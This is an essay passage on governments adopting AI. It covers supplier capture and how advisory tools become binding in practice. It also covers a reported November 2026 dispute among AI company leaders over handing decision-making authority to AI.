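Vaintrob wants governments to adopt AI sooner partly so that they do not have to rush later. If agencies move slowly now, she argues, pressure will build until a conspicuous failure forces them to hurry. They would then have less time for testing, the models would be more powerful and more dangerous to deploy badly, and there would probably be fewer companies to buy from. She recommends preparing for this with teams of experts the government can borrow at short notice, tools tested in advance, and staff who can take over if an automated system fails.

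The eight cases offer little support for this prediction. Illinois took seven years to employ its sociologist-actuaries after the parole scandal of 1926. The first sepsis model, the clearest case of careless adoption, spread in ordinary times. Still, none of the older aids improved as fast as AI does, so officials never faced the same pressure to catch up.

Her other main worry is capture, in which a company or small group gains influence over a government through the tools it supplies. A supplier could shape what a system recommends, or become so hard to replace that officials hesitate to regulate it. One part of a government could also gain power over the rest. The Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts when she wrote.

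Readers used some of these points to criticize her proposal. One argued that a government that depends on AI will be reluctant to restrict it, and that American AI regulation is held back more by a lack of will than by a lack of competence. He also objected that she gave no evidence for her claim that gradual adoption is safer. Another doubted that outside preparation would help much, since a ministry would still have to adopt the prepared tools during the crisis, with the same approvals and training as any others. She replied that governments need both will and competence, and that suppliers would have even more influence over an agency with no experts of its own.

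Of the objections that better procurement wouldn't answer, dependence on a supplier seems to me the most serious, and it applies mainly to binding use. An agency can drop a supplier and carry on if it takes AI advice alongside its own staff's judgement, but not if it has let those staff go.

### When advice becomes binding

An advisory tool can become binding in practice without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a benefits office's software is wrong in one case out of 20, and officers overrule it in one case out of 1,000. Its recommendation then stands in the other 999, and even if officers are right every time they overrule it, they correct only 2% of its errors.

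Forethought lists overconfidence among the harms its own tools could cause, and recommends tracking and publishing where they perform well and badly. An office could also count how often its staff overrule the tool. A low count would be a good sign if the tool is rarely wrong, but a bad one if errors keep turning up later.

An office that relies on a tool also loses its means of checking the tool. Parallel running compares the tool with the older method, which is no longer possible after some years in which nobody has made the judgement unaided. Staff could keep the skill by judging some cases before the tool does, but managers who bought the tool to save time will be tempted to stop this.

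If many institutions use the same model, they will make the same mistakes at the same time. Ministries with different human advisers are unlikely to all misjudge a crisis in the same way.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late November, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making people should give to AI. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if statistics show that they are safer.

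Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills also quotes him as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

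Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, named the underlying attitude in a Harvard lecture, which he published as an essay giving his own views, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He said people in the industry share an intuition that AI will take over running society, without agreeing that this is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

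Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He did not address his earlier remarks (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*). All these companies sell AI, and some executives privately worry that talk of handing over decisions adds to a public backlash, so their statements are a poor guide to what they would do.

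Castro separates the question of whether AI should govern people from the question of whether it should do more tasks unsupervised. AI decisions can be binding in either case. A car that brakes by itself makes a binding decision, but within rules that people wrote and can change. Lenders have made scores binding on loan applications for decades under the same kind of rules.

The comparison with cars works only where someone can show that AI does better. Crashes are frequent enough to count, and everyone agrees that fewer is better, so a self-driving car can have a parity date with human drivers. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. Counting outcomes could not show that an AI does this better than a parliament, because people disagree about what a good distribution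 is. Making the AI's decisions binding would therefore rest on trust alone. Virginia's judges faced a smaller version of this problem with young defendants.

The public argument was about openly handing over power. Little of it concerned ministers who still sign the final decision but have nobody left who can question the recommendation.
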